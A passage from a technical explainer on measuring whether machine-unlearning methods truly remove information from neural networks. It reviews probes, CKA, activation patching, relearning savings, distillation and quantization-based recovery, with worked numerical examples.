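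Gao and colleagues explain why this often works. In a well-trained classifier, the last-layer activations for pictures of one class cluster around an average, and that class's output weights point towards the average. After forgetting, the clusters mostly remained, but the forgotten class's output weights no longer pointed towards its cluster. When the researchers used random labels to make a network forget aeroplanes, its output accuracy on them fell to zero within a few iterations, while probe accuracy stayed almost the same.

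When forgetting with random labels changed only the output layer, accuracy was 0% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 93.4% on the other classes. When it changed the whole network, accuracy was 0% and 92.9%. Output accuracy therefore does not show whether a method has changed the layers before the output layer.

Even a method that has to change the body may leave much of the forgotten information there. In *FG-OrIU*, Feng, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied incremental unlearning, in which deletion requests arrive one after another. One of their networks recognised the faces of 100 people, and four successive requests each removed 20 of them. They kept the output layer fixed during forgetting, so every method had to change the body. To test recovery, they froze the body and trained a new output layer on all the training data, including the forgotten people. With existing methods, this restored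 15% to 70% of the original performance. The original network recognised about 74% of the faces, so the restored accuracy was roughly 11% to 52%.

Feng and colleagues call this superficial forgetting and report that their own method made recovery infeasible. But the study lacks a usable retrained reference. Its retrained network trained for only as many epochs (passes through the data) as the forgetting methods did, and after the first request it recognised fewer than 10% of the remaining people. A properly retrained network might well support a good new output layer even for people it had never seen, since face recognition systems routinely add new people without retraining the body. The 15% to 70% range therefore measures how much performance came back, but we can't tell how much of it came from memory of the forgotten people.

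The same uncertainty affects research on accidental forgetting. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks in sequence, each with ten classes from CIFAR-100, without using any method to preserve performance on earlier tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. They then trained a new output layer on the first task's data, with the rest of the network frozen, and accuracy rose to 41.5%, or 75.7% of the original level. They conclude that the forgetting was mostly a loss of access to knowledge the network still held.

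Their probes of individual layers suggest another explanation for at least part of the recovery:

| Layer group | Probe accuracy after task 1 | Probe accuracy after task 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest to the input) | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 66.3% |
| 3 | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| 4 (closest to the output) | 61.6% | 46.8% |

In the first two groups, probes did better on the first task after the network had trained on nine other tasks. The later tasks contained none of the first task's classes, so the improvement must have come from features the network learned that are useful for pictures in general, rather than from memory of the first task. A network trained only on the nine later tasks would have some of these features too, but Trivedi and Melwani report no such control. They acknowledge earlier warnings that a successful probe does not by itself prove that knowledge survived. They reply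 in part that copies of the network saved after each task still performed as before, but those copies don't show what the final network contains.

The 75.7% figure also depends on the details of the fit. The probe on the last layer group and the new output layer are both linear classifiers on the end of the same frozen body, but the probe reached 46.8% and the new output layer reached 41.5%. A comparison between a treated network and its reference should therefore use identical training settings.

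### Comparing two networks with CKA

A probe tests for one chosen piece of information. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks' representations as a whole. Testers run the same n examples through both networks and record the activations of one layer from each. They put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per example and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

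CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ is an n × n table that shows how similar the first network's representations are for each pair of examples, and YYᵀ does the same for the second network. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up the results. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score requires no labels. A score of 1 means the two tables have the same pattern, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

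For example, the inputs might be four pictures: a red car, a blue car, a red truck and a blue truck. Network A has a single unit that responds to the type of vehicle, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1). Its table XXᵀ contains 1 for every pair of the same type and −1 for every other pair. Each of the 16 entries squares to 1, so ‖XXᵀ‖ = √16 = 4.

Network B has activations (−3, −3, 3, 3). Its table is nine times A's, so its CKA with A is (9 × 16) / (4 × 36) = 1. Changing the sign or scale of the activations doesn't affect CKA, and neither does a rotation that mixes the units together, so *POUR* (2025) uses CKA to compare networks from different training runs. Network C responds only to colour, with activations (1, −1, 1, −1). When its table is multiplied by A's, the positive and negative products cancel, so its CKA with A is 0.

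Network D has two units, one for type and one for colour. Its CKA with A is 16 / (4 × √32), or about 0.71, even though it holds all the information that A does. If its type unit responds only a tenth as strongly, CKA drops to 0.01, but a linear probe could still separate cars from trucks perfectly by reading that unit. A low CKA score therefore does not prove that information has gone. This also happens in practice. In a follow-up, *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) found that a refitted output layer averaged about 70% accuracy on the first task over the ten-task sequence, even though the CKA between the last layer group and its state after the first task fell to 0.49.

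### Why the retrained reference is the better comparison

Distance from the original model shows only how much a network has changed, so even a full reset would score well. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compares outputs, representations and relearning on the same networks. One method it tested had a CKA similarity of only 0.017 to the retrained references on the forgotten class, and its accuracy on the retained classes was 28%. Comparing a network with the retrained reference reveals this kind of damage, because the reference works normally on the retained data.

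Comparison with the retrained network can also show that a forgetting method changed little. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that every method it tested left the network more similar to the original model than to the retrained one. A realistic target for similarity to the retrained network is below 1, however, because even networks retrained with different seeds do not match each other perfectly (*AI Engram*, 2026). When no retrained network is available, *POUR* uses the original model instead, which saves computation but makes damage hard to distinguish from forgetting.

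In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) give another reason for using the reference, which is that forgetting may require a network to learn something new. They construct a dataset in which a simple shortcut predicts every label. A more complex pattern predicts the right labels in the retain set but the wrong ones in the forget set, and they scale the data so that the pattern's effects in the two sets cancel. A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut, but one trained without the forget set comes to rely on the complex pattern, even if the forget set is an arbitrarily small share of the data. A method that only weakened existing features could not reproduce that result. The construction proves that this can happen but not how often it does, since the effects are unlikely to cancel so exactly in real datasets.

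Their experiments suggest that the mismatch matters in practice. They applied eight methods for forgetting 20% of CIFAR-100, then measured how many of the retrained networks' features were missing from each model when it processed photographs of flowers. A score of zero meant that none were missing. The original model scored 0.049, and the eight treated models scored between 0.050 and 0.160. On this measure, none of the methods had brought the network closer to the retrained networks.

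Dolgova and colleagues also prove that two networks with identical outputs on a set of examples but different representations can behave differently after a very small update. In their setup, each network takes one training step on its output layer only, separately for each example. The total disagreement between the networks after these steps, adjusted for step size, depends exactly on the difference between their tables of pairwise similarities. CKA compares the same tables after centring and scaling them.

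*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses CKA alongside other measures to separate reversible from irreversible forgetting in language models. In the reversible cases, accuracy collapsed while the representations stayed largely intact, and brief fine-tuning restored performance. In the irreversible cases, the representations had changed substantially. Irreversible forgetting is not necessarily a success, because a method can destroy the model's general abilities along with the information. After 100 deletion requests at a high learning rate, for example, training on random labels had reduced accuracy to zero on both the forget set and the retain set, and fine-tuning restored almost none of it on either set.

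### Copying activations between networks

Probes and CKA show what information the activations contain, but not whether a network could use it. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run into another and observing how the output changes. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns this test into a score for language models, the Unlearning Depth Score, which uses the original model, the treated model and the retrained reference. The original model always receives the copied activations, because its later layers can still turn them into the forgotten answer.

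All three models process the same question and correct answer. Testers first record the probability that the original model gives to each token in the key part of the answer, such as a name. They then choose a layer and replace the original model's activations with the reference's, only at the positions where the model predicts those tokens. The rest of the original model runs as usual. The average fall in log-probability over the tokens is

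d₁ = average of [log p(original) − log p(original with reference activations)]

A large d₁ means the original model had information at that layer that the reference lacks. The score ignores layers where d₁ is 0.05 or less. This can happen in early layers, for instance, where the original model may be able to reconstruct the answer from the rest of the question.

The testers then repeat the procedure with activations from the treated model, which gives a second fall, d₂. The share of the information erased at that layer is d₂/d₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The score for one answer is an average over the layers, weighted by d₁:

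Score = Σ d₁ · (d₂/d₁, limited to 0–1) / Σ d₁

The score is 0 if the original model can still recover the answer from the treated model's activations, and 1 if those activations are no more useful for this than the reference's. The final score is the average over all the answers.

The next table shows some of the layers for one answer, "historical fiction". The developers had trained the treated model to prefer "I don't know".

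| Layer | d₁ (from the reference) | d₂ (from the treated model) | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

At layer 15, the reference's activations cut the probability of a typical answer token to about 18% of its earlier value, while the treated model's activations cut it only to about 65%. The score over all qualifying layers was 0.209, so most of the information was still usable. A simpler test, the logit lens, feeds intermediate activations directly into the model's output layer, and it gave 0.801 for the same answer. According to Lee and colleagues, the treatment had changed the form of the activations so that the output layer could no longer decode them directly, but the original model's remaining layers could still convert them into a usable form.

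To check the score, Lee and colleagues applied it to models that had never trained on 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set. For the smallest Llama model, the scores were 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000 (the last by construction, since that model was also the reference). The score also ranked first in their own comparison of 20 metrics. However, a single average can hide large differences within one model. One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on questions about names, books and other facts.

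The limit at 1 means the score cannot detect a model that has overshot the reference. The evidence so far covers only short factual answers from TOFU. Without a reference, testers can still use d₂ alone, which ranked 150 treated models almost exactly as the score did but doesn't show how close any of them came to complete erasure.

### Restoring features in the treated network

*Suppression or Deletion* copies in the opposite direction, from the original model into the treated one. The study used a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, pretrained on a very large image collection and then trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The researchers then used twelve methods, including retraining, to make it forget birds or petrol pumps. To find the features for a class, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a longer list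 of features, only a few of which are active at once. Switching off the 20 features that best matched birds lowered the original model's accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points and barely affected other classes.

The researchers then changed each of these features in the treated network according to

new value = treated value + 10 × (original value − treated value)

and let the remaining layers produce an answer. The table shows accuracy on birds for some of the methods. The study groups Bad-T with SSD as a method that weakens weights, and EU-K resets layers.

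| Method | Before restoration | Restored at layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SalUn | 0% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 2.2% | 26.4% | 48.3% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

With restoration at layer 10, eight of the twelve methods exceeded 80%, and the study concludes that most methods only suppress a class. But one of the eight was the retrained network, which started from the model already trained on the large image collection. The study attributes its recovery to features from that earlier training. The retrained network had therefore already learned about birds, so it can't show how much recovery is normal for a network that never did, and the study has no other baseline.

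The copying procedure also favors success. If a feature has a value of 2 in the original model and 0 in the treated one, its new value is 20, ten times what the original produced for that picture. The test supplies the bird signal from outside and checks whether the later layers still respond to it, so a success does not show that the treated network can produce the signal itself. A failure is ambiguous too, because EU-K's reset layers may no longer respond to the old signal even if earlier layers still compute features that identify birds. A linear probe on the treated network's own activations could check this. The features also depend on the autoencoder's settings, and the study cites evidence that autoencoders can find features even in networks with random weights.

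### What activations can miss

A linear probe misses information that only a more complex calculation could extract. A stronger probe can find some of it, but it can also learn more of the task by itself. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) compared a linear probe with a two-layer one on CIFAR-10. The two-layer probe raised the score of a network made to forget by fine-tuning from 90.2% to 93.5%, and that of the retrained reference from 83.3% to 86.7%. The excess over the reference was almost the same, at 6.9 points with the linear probe and 6.8 with the two-layer one, so the choice of probe mattered much less here than subtracting the reference.

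Information in the weights may also never reach the activations during a test. Suppose a forgetting method stops a language model's early layers from recognising the name of the novelist Varga. The later layers may still store her connection with Lisbon, but questions about her no longer activate it. A probe would then fail to detect the city, and activation patching would have little to copy. Lee and colleagues cite work suggesting that real methods can have a similar effect. In that work, forgetting by fine-tuning changed how strongly a model's final layers drew on stored information but left it intact.

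Testers can reduce this risk by probing several layers and by using different wordings, languages and aliases, since asking about the same fact in another way may activate the weights. They can also inspect the weights directly. Lee and colleagues describe a method that translates the vectors stored in a layer into the words they make more likely, and it has found traces of forgotten knowledge. But this kind of search finds only information stored in a form that the testers know how to read. Further training can recover information stored in other forms, because it changes the weights and may reconnect what the forgetting method cut off.

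## Measuring how cheaply the information can be relearned

Testers retrain the treated network on the forgotten material and count the steps, tokens or examples it needs to reach a set performance. A low count suggests that some of the earlier learning survived. But networks also learn some things quickly the first time, so the count means little without a comparison.

### Savings

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the oldest version of this test in 1885. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed how long it took him to learn the same lists again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write his measure as

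Q(t) = (L − Lₜ) / L

where L is the time he first needed to learn a list and Lₜ is the time he needed to relearn it after a delay t. Savings are 1 if he still knows the whole list and 0 if relearning takes as long as learning did. After 24 hours his savings were 0.337, so material that first took 1,270 seconds would take about 842 seconds the next day. The measure can detect a memory too weak for the person to recall anything.

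The same formula works for neural networks, with a more general comparison:

savings = (cost for control − cost for forgotten material) / cost for control

If a network needs 200 steps to learn the control material and 50 to relearn the forgotten material, savings are (200 − 50) / 200 = 0.75. Equal step counts give zero. A negative value means the forgotten material was harder to learn than the control.

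Psychologists now rarely use savings, for reasons that also matter for networks. Practice makes people faster at memorising lists, even lists they have never seen. Scores are also unreliable when the learner must reach perfect performance, although a lower target, such as 80% correct, helps. Comparing the sizes of two savings scores is valid only if learning proceeds at a steady rate.

Murre and Chessa show what a steady rate would give. If memory strength grows by ν per second, learning a list produces a strength of νL. After a delay, a share f(t) remains, and relearning has to supply the rest:

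νL = νL · f(t) + νLₜ

Dividing by νL and rearranging gives (L − Lₜ)/L = f(t). Savings then equal the share of the memory that remains, regardless of the target or the original strength. Ebbinghaus's data fit this assumption well, but networks usually violate it. Their accuracy often rises sharply in the first few steps and then slowly, so their savings depend on the target.

Networks also show the practice effect. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned ten tasks one after another and kept retraining on the earlier ones. The amount of retraining needed to restore an old task fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had trained on it. But from the third task on, new tasks also became easier to learn, so faster learning doesn't always mean the network remembers the task.

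### The 2019 relearn-time test

Golatkar and colleagues introduced relearning as a test of deliberate forgetting in 2019. They trained each treated classifier on the forget set again and counted the epochs until its loss fell to a fixed threshold. They did the same with the retrained references.

After gradient ascent or random labels, the CIFAR-10 networks got 88% to 100% of a forgotten class wrong, close to the retrained networks' 100%, but they relearned the class very quickly. So did networks with the output unit deleted. The noise-based methods that Golatkar and colleagues proposed produced relearn times closer to those of the retrained networks. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that the other methods had removed very little information.

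They describe a slow relearn time as ideal, but the relearn time of retrained networks sets a limit on how slow it should be. A network that takes far longer than those may simply have become hard to train, and it has not forgotten better.

Epochs are also hard to compare, because their length depends on the size of the forget set. An epoch covers 5,000 images if the forget set is a whole CIFAR-10 class but only 100 if it has 100 images, so the same number of epochs can mean 50 times as much training. Some later studies measured relearning in seconds, which makes the result depend on the hardware. Steps are easier to compare if the tester also states how many examples each step uses. For language models, the tester can count tokens instead of examples.

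### Ways to score a relearning curve

A relearning curve shows performance on the forgotten material as training proceeds. Testers can reduce it to one number by counting the steps or tokens needed to reach a threshold, or by recording the accuracy after a preset amount of training. Savings and the anamnesis index are measures that compare threshold counts.

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) defined the anamnesis index in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*. The tester counts the steps that a network needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes:

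Anamnesis index = steps for the treated network / steps for the retrained reference

The ideal value is 1. A much lower value suggests that information remains, and a much higher one suggests that the method changed the network too much. If savings are calculated with the same threshold and with the retrained reference as the control, they equal 1 minus the index.

An area measure uses the whole curve. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the network's excess error over K steps of relearning:

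RCD = Σ [Φ(θₜ) − Φ(θ*)], for t = 0 to K

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, θ* for weights fully trained on the forget set, and Φ for the error on the forget set. A network that relearns slowly accumulates more error and gets a higher score.

These measures can disagree when two curves cross. Suppose the original model had 95% accuracy on a forgotten class, and testers retrain two treated networks and a reference on it:

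| Accuracy after | 0 steps | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Network B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 5% | 15% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

The next table gives scores for the same three curves. A curve reaches a threshold at the first test point at or above it. The area is the total error over the run, calculated by joining the test points with straight lines and expressed as the equivalent number of steps at 100% error.

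| Measure | Network A | Network B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to 50% accuracy | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Savings at 50% | 0.75 | 0 | – |
| Steps to 90% accuracy | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Savings at 90% | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| Anamnesis index, 5-point margin | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy after 20 steps | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Accuracy after 80 steps | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Area over 160 steps | 41 | 40 | 58 |
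| Area over the first 40 steps | 19 | 27 | 32 |

With a threshold of 50%, A seems to have kept a great deal and B nothing, but the ranking reverses at 90%. A tester who picks one threshold after seeing the curves can therefore reach either conclusion. The area over the full run shows that both networks relearned more easily than the reference, but it doesn't show how they differ. Fixing the threshold beforehand and publishing the whole curve is safer.

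Area measures also mix the speed of relearning with the starting point, since a network with a higher initial error accumulates more error even if it learns at the same rate. Tran and Woo treat a higher score as better, so a method can score well by damaging the network. SalUn, for example, scored high on their measure, but in one of their experiments its accuracy on the retain set was 57%, compared with 93% for the retrained network.

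### Choosing the baseline

Ebbinghaus used the effort of the original learning as his control. This control works for a network only if nothing else has changed since the network first learned the material. But a network that started from random weights had to learn edges, textures and shapes before it could learn any class, and it doesn't have to learn them again. Its savings will therefore look high even if it has lost everything about the class.

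A retrained reference avoids this problem because it has the same general knowledge as the treated network. But the comparison is only valid if the treated network is otherwise just as easy to train. If the forgetting method made learning harder in general, the network may relearn the information slowly even if it survived. Relearning speed also depends on how the method scaled the weights.

Matched control material is similar to the forget set in kind and difficulty, but the treated network has never seen it. Testers train the treated network on both sets and compare how much training each takes, so any general damage to the network affects both measurements. This assumes that the two sets are equally hard and that the forgetting method didn't impair the network's ability to learn one more than the other. For example, a method that makes a network forget trucks may also make it slow to learn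 vans.

Suppose a network first needed 1,000 steps to learn a class, and relearns it in 200 steps after treatment. A retrained reference also needs 200 steps to learn the class, but the treated network needs 500 to learn a comparable new class. Savings are 0.80 against the original 1,000 steps, 0 against the reference and 0.60 against the new class. The most likely explanation is that the treatment damaged the network's ability to learn but left part of the class in place, which the comparison with the reference alone would not reveal.

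Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used an unusually strict control to study accidental forgetting in a small Qwen model. Each of 576 invented facts linked a name to one of eight possible answers. In one version of the training, the model learned the correct link. In another, it saw the name and the answer just as often, but never linked. In a third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. In every version, the model then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, which made it partly forget the old ones.

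On the 192 facts reserved for the final test, the model learned links faster when it had once known them than when it had never seen them. Averaged over the early part of relearning, the odds of the correct answer rose about 19% more for the links it had once known. The result held in all three training runs. The model had no advantage over the control when it had previously learned a wrong answer, so practice with the question doesn't explain the effect. Relearning a fact took about 18% fewer training steps than learning a completely new one.

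The forgetting in this experiment was incomplete. Before relearning began, the model still favoured the correct answers to the facts it had learned, and that advantage was larger than the measured savings. Zhou subtracted each fact's starting level and also adjusted for it statistically, and the effect remained. Attempts to make the model forget more left it useless, so the experiment cannot show whether savings survive once the outputs contain no trace of a fact.

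The number of training steps also mattered here, because the gap in the probability of the correct answer peaked after about two steps and had almost closed by step 16. A test with more steps would have missed it. Zhou averaged the gains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, which gives early learning more weight than an ordinary area measure and relies less on any single point.

### Distilling into a fresh network

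Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to test whether a network that matches a reference network's outputs also needs the same amount of training to relearn the information.

In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs on both languages until their outputs nearly matched. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the reference in the same way. Finally, they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps.

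The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference, although their outputs had been almost the same. The student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the reference. Both students had learned from the same teacher, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights. A second experiment, in which the forgotten skills were multiplication and division, gave the same pattern.

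A developer who wants a model to forget something usually has no such reference model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary forgetting methods first, then distilled the treated models into fresh ones. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit depended on the teacher. On the arithmetic task, RMU left 62% accuracy on the retained skills and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, while a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible left 80% and 1.3%. The student trained on RMU's outputs also resisted relearning less than the other method's student did.

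Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried a partial reset. It shrinks the treated model's weights, adds some random noise and then repairs the damage by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) · treated weights + α · β · noise

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. To score the result, they compared performance P on the forgotten material after relearning:

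Robustness = (P after partial reset − P after forgetting alone) / (P with filtered data − P after forgetting alone)

For example, if accuracy after relearning is 80% for the model that was treated but not reset, 30% for a model trained on filtered data, and 45% for the partly reset model, robustness is (45 − 80) / (30 − 80) = 0.70. A score of 1 means that the partial reset worked as well as filtering the training data.

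Larger values of α made the model more robust but required more computation. The strongest setting matched data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining. The results were less convincing for an existing model with about 2 billion parameters, where the forget set came from WMDP. Resistance to relearning improved, but the average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar tradeoff between the two. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training data.

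### Suppression during pretraining

Developers can also try to train a model from the start so that certain knowledge is hard for it to learn later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained language models of four sizes on educational web pages, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the 20% of the text that a classifier rated most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text. They call this suppression, but most of the medical text was never used in ordinary training, so the model had much less medical knowledge to suppress than one treated after training.

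To measure how much text each model needed to relearn the information, they fine-tuned it on PubMed, a collection of medical research texts. They counted the tokens it took to predict new PubMed text as well as a model of the same size trained without any filtering. The table gives these counts in millions. Token filtering hides individual medical words from the model, and the RMU models are filtered models that received RMU after training.

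| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning the information took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after document filtering, and 14 times as much as after RMU. The training needed to undo suppression grew more than fivefold with model size, while the amount needed to undo RMU hardly changed. General performance on the retained text stayed close to the unfiltered model's.

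The absolute amounts of fine-tuning are small. Each step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest model recovered in about 2.5 steps after document filtering, fewer than 4 after RMU and 51 after suppression. The 2.09 million tokens needed after suppression are 0.010% of the pretraining data. Details of the fine-tuning setup could account for the difference of about one step between filtering and RMU, but not for the much larger effect of suppression.

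With the filtered model as the control, savings for the suppressed model are (0.10 − 2.09) / 0.10, or about −20. The suppressed model was much harder to teach than the filtered model, which had seen little medicine. A developer trying to hinder misuse may want this resistance, but a model without medical training would not show it.

The choice of threshold also affected this result. When the 521-million-parameter models reached the target on PubMed text, all of them were still worse at medical questions than the unfiltered model. In longer fine-tuning runs on the two largest sizes, token filtering and suppression ended up with about the same performance on those questions, so testing only medical questions at the end of the run would not have shown the ninefold gap in PubMed tokens for the largest model.

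The loss before fine-tuning also did not predict how much fine-tuning was needed to relearn the information. Optimizers use running statistics of past gradients to set how far each weight moves. In the smallest model, suppression raised PubMed loss by 10.99 when it shared these statistics with ordinary training, but by only 0.47 when it used separate ones. Relearning took nearly the same amount of fine-tuning in both cases, at 1.62 and 1.66 times the amount needed after filtering.

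Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so their three fine-tuning seeds don't show how much a different pretraining run would change the result. Every model also reached the target within the budget. The experiments show that the attacks Glarou and Jaggi tried were harder, on medicine and at modest model sizes.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

Some forgotten answers come back without any training. Developers often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so many slightly different weights round to the same value.

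Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.312 in the original model rounds to 0.3. If a forgetting method moves it to 0.318, it still rounds to 0.3, so rounding undoes the change. A shift of 0.006 has only about a 6% chance of changing the rounded value. With 8 bits, there are 256 values over the same range, about 0.00625 apart, and the chance rises to 96%. Forgetting methods often make changes this small because they use low learning rates and train on the retain set to keep the model useful.

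Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Models treated with methods that try to preserve their usefulness kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference, as expected from the arithmetic above.

The return of forgotten information after rounding is strong evidence of suppression because rounding supplies no information about the forget set. Ordinary relearning does supply such information, so Deeb and Roger train on some forgotten facts and test on others. A failure to recover the information by rounding doesn't show that it was removed, because a method with a higher learning rate can change the weights enough for the changes to survive rounding and still leave the information in the network. Testers should round the retrained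 reference in the same way, since rounding also changes a model's answers for other reasons.

### Settings to report

A relearning cost describes a network together with a training procedure, so other researchers need the details of both:

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | The values tried, the schedule and the value chosen for each network |
| Optimizer | The type, and whether it starts without statistics from earlier training |
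| Data | Whether the network trains on the forget set itself or related material, and how many examples each step uses |
| Budget | The maximum number of steps or tokens, and how often the tester measures performance |
| Target | The metric and threshold, chosen before the test |
| Seeds | The number of original models, forgetting runs and relearning runs |

The optimizer can matter as much as the forgetting method. When Tran and Woo relearned image classes with plain gradient descent, adding noise to the weights during forgetting usually delayed relearning. But when they used the Adam optimizer to relearn forbidden content in an image generator, adding noise sped up relearning. For instance, adding gradient ascent and noise to SalUn lowered its score from 530 to 507. They attribute the reversal to Adam, although the model and the task had also changed. The learning rate had less influence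 on their classifiers. The ranking of methods stayed mostly the same across a hundredfold range of rates, but very low rates made some methods hard to tell apart.

Testers should tune these settings to the fastest recovery they can find, because an attacker would do the same and a badly chosen learning rate can make any forgetting method look robust. If one rate restores the information in 10 steps and another takes 100, the correct measurement is 10. Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tuned at several learning rates and reported the greatest recovery at each number of steps. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that gave the fastest recovery for each model and checked that higher and lower rates did worse. They also fine-tuned each model with the optimizer used in its pretraining, because switching optimizers slowed recovery.

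The control needs equally careful tuning. Suppose the forgotten material takes 50 steps to relearn at its best learning rate and the control takes 200 steps at the same rate, so savings appear to be 0.75. If the control would have taken 60 steps at a different rate, the true savings are 0.17.

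## Telling recovered facts from newly taught ones

A relearning test usually trains the network on the same material it should have lost. If the network then answers correctly, it may have kept the answers, or it may have learned them from the training examples. Savings address this by comparing how much training the network and a control need, but they depend on the control being well matched. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed instead testing the network on forgotten facts that the retraining left out.

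### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

The test needs a collection of facts that nobody could infer from one another. For example, Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980, and neither date helps anyone guess the other. Developers apply the forgetting method to the whole collection, then split the collection at random into two parts, T and V. They retrain the treated network on T and test it on the facts in V, which it has not been trained on since the forgetting.

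If the method removed the facts, training on T cannot bring back V, because neither T nor the weights contain the answers to V. If the method only hid the facts, it probably hid T and V in much the same way. Training on T may then make both accessible again, and any above-chance accuracy on V must come from facts still stored in the weights.

Retraining is only one way to use T, so Deeb and Roger define the quality of a forgetting method U by the most successful attack:

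score(U) = max over attacks of E[accuracy on V after an attack that uses only T]

Here E is the average over random splits into T and V, and a lower score is better. High accuracy on V means high mutual information between the weights and the answers, while accuracy near chance is only weak evidence that the information is gone. A retraining run therefore gives a lower bound on how much an attacker could recover.

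### Results for facts from pretraining

Deeb and Roger built four sets of four-option questions. They divided each set into five parts of 157 questions and used four parts (628 questions) as T and the other as V.

| Set | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, with different subject areas in T and V | Pretraining |
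| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without overlapping ones | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The forgetting methods worked on plain statements, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. For the main results, each method was only strong enough to lower accuracy on the retained material by up to 5%. The measure of success is

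Recovery rate = accuracy on V of the treated model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T

The original model also trains on T, so practice with the question format affects both numbers.

For the three sets of pretraining facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to Years so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the forgotten dates. The need to preserve other abilities therefore doesn't explain why RMU failed to remove the dates.

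The formula somewhat overstates recovery because it uses raw accuracy, which includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 75% after retraining and the treated model scores 66%, the recovery rate is 66/75, or 88%. But guessing gives 25%, so the treated model has regained (66 − 25) / (75 − 25), or 82%, of the original model's advantage over guessing. A model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate of 25/75, or 33%.

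Deeb and Roger also chose the best learning rate and epoch by accuracy on V itself, which raises the scores a little. They estimate the sampling uncertainty at no more than about 5.5 percentage points. Neither problem is large enough to explain the result.

### Are the facts really independent?

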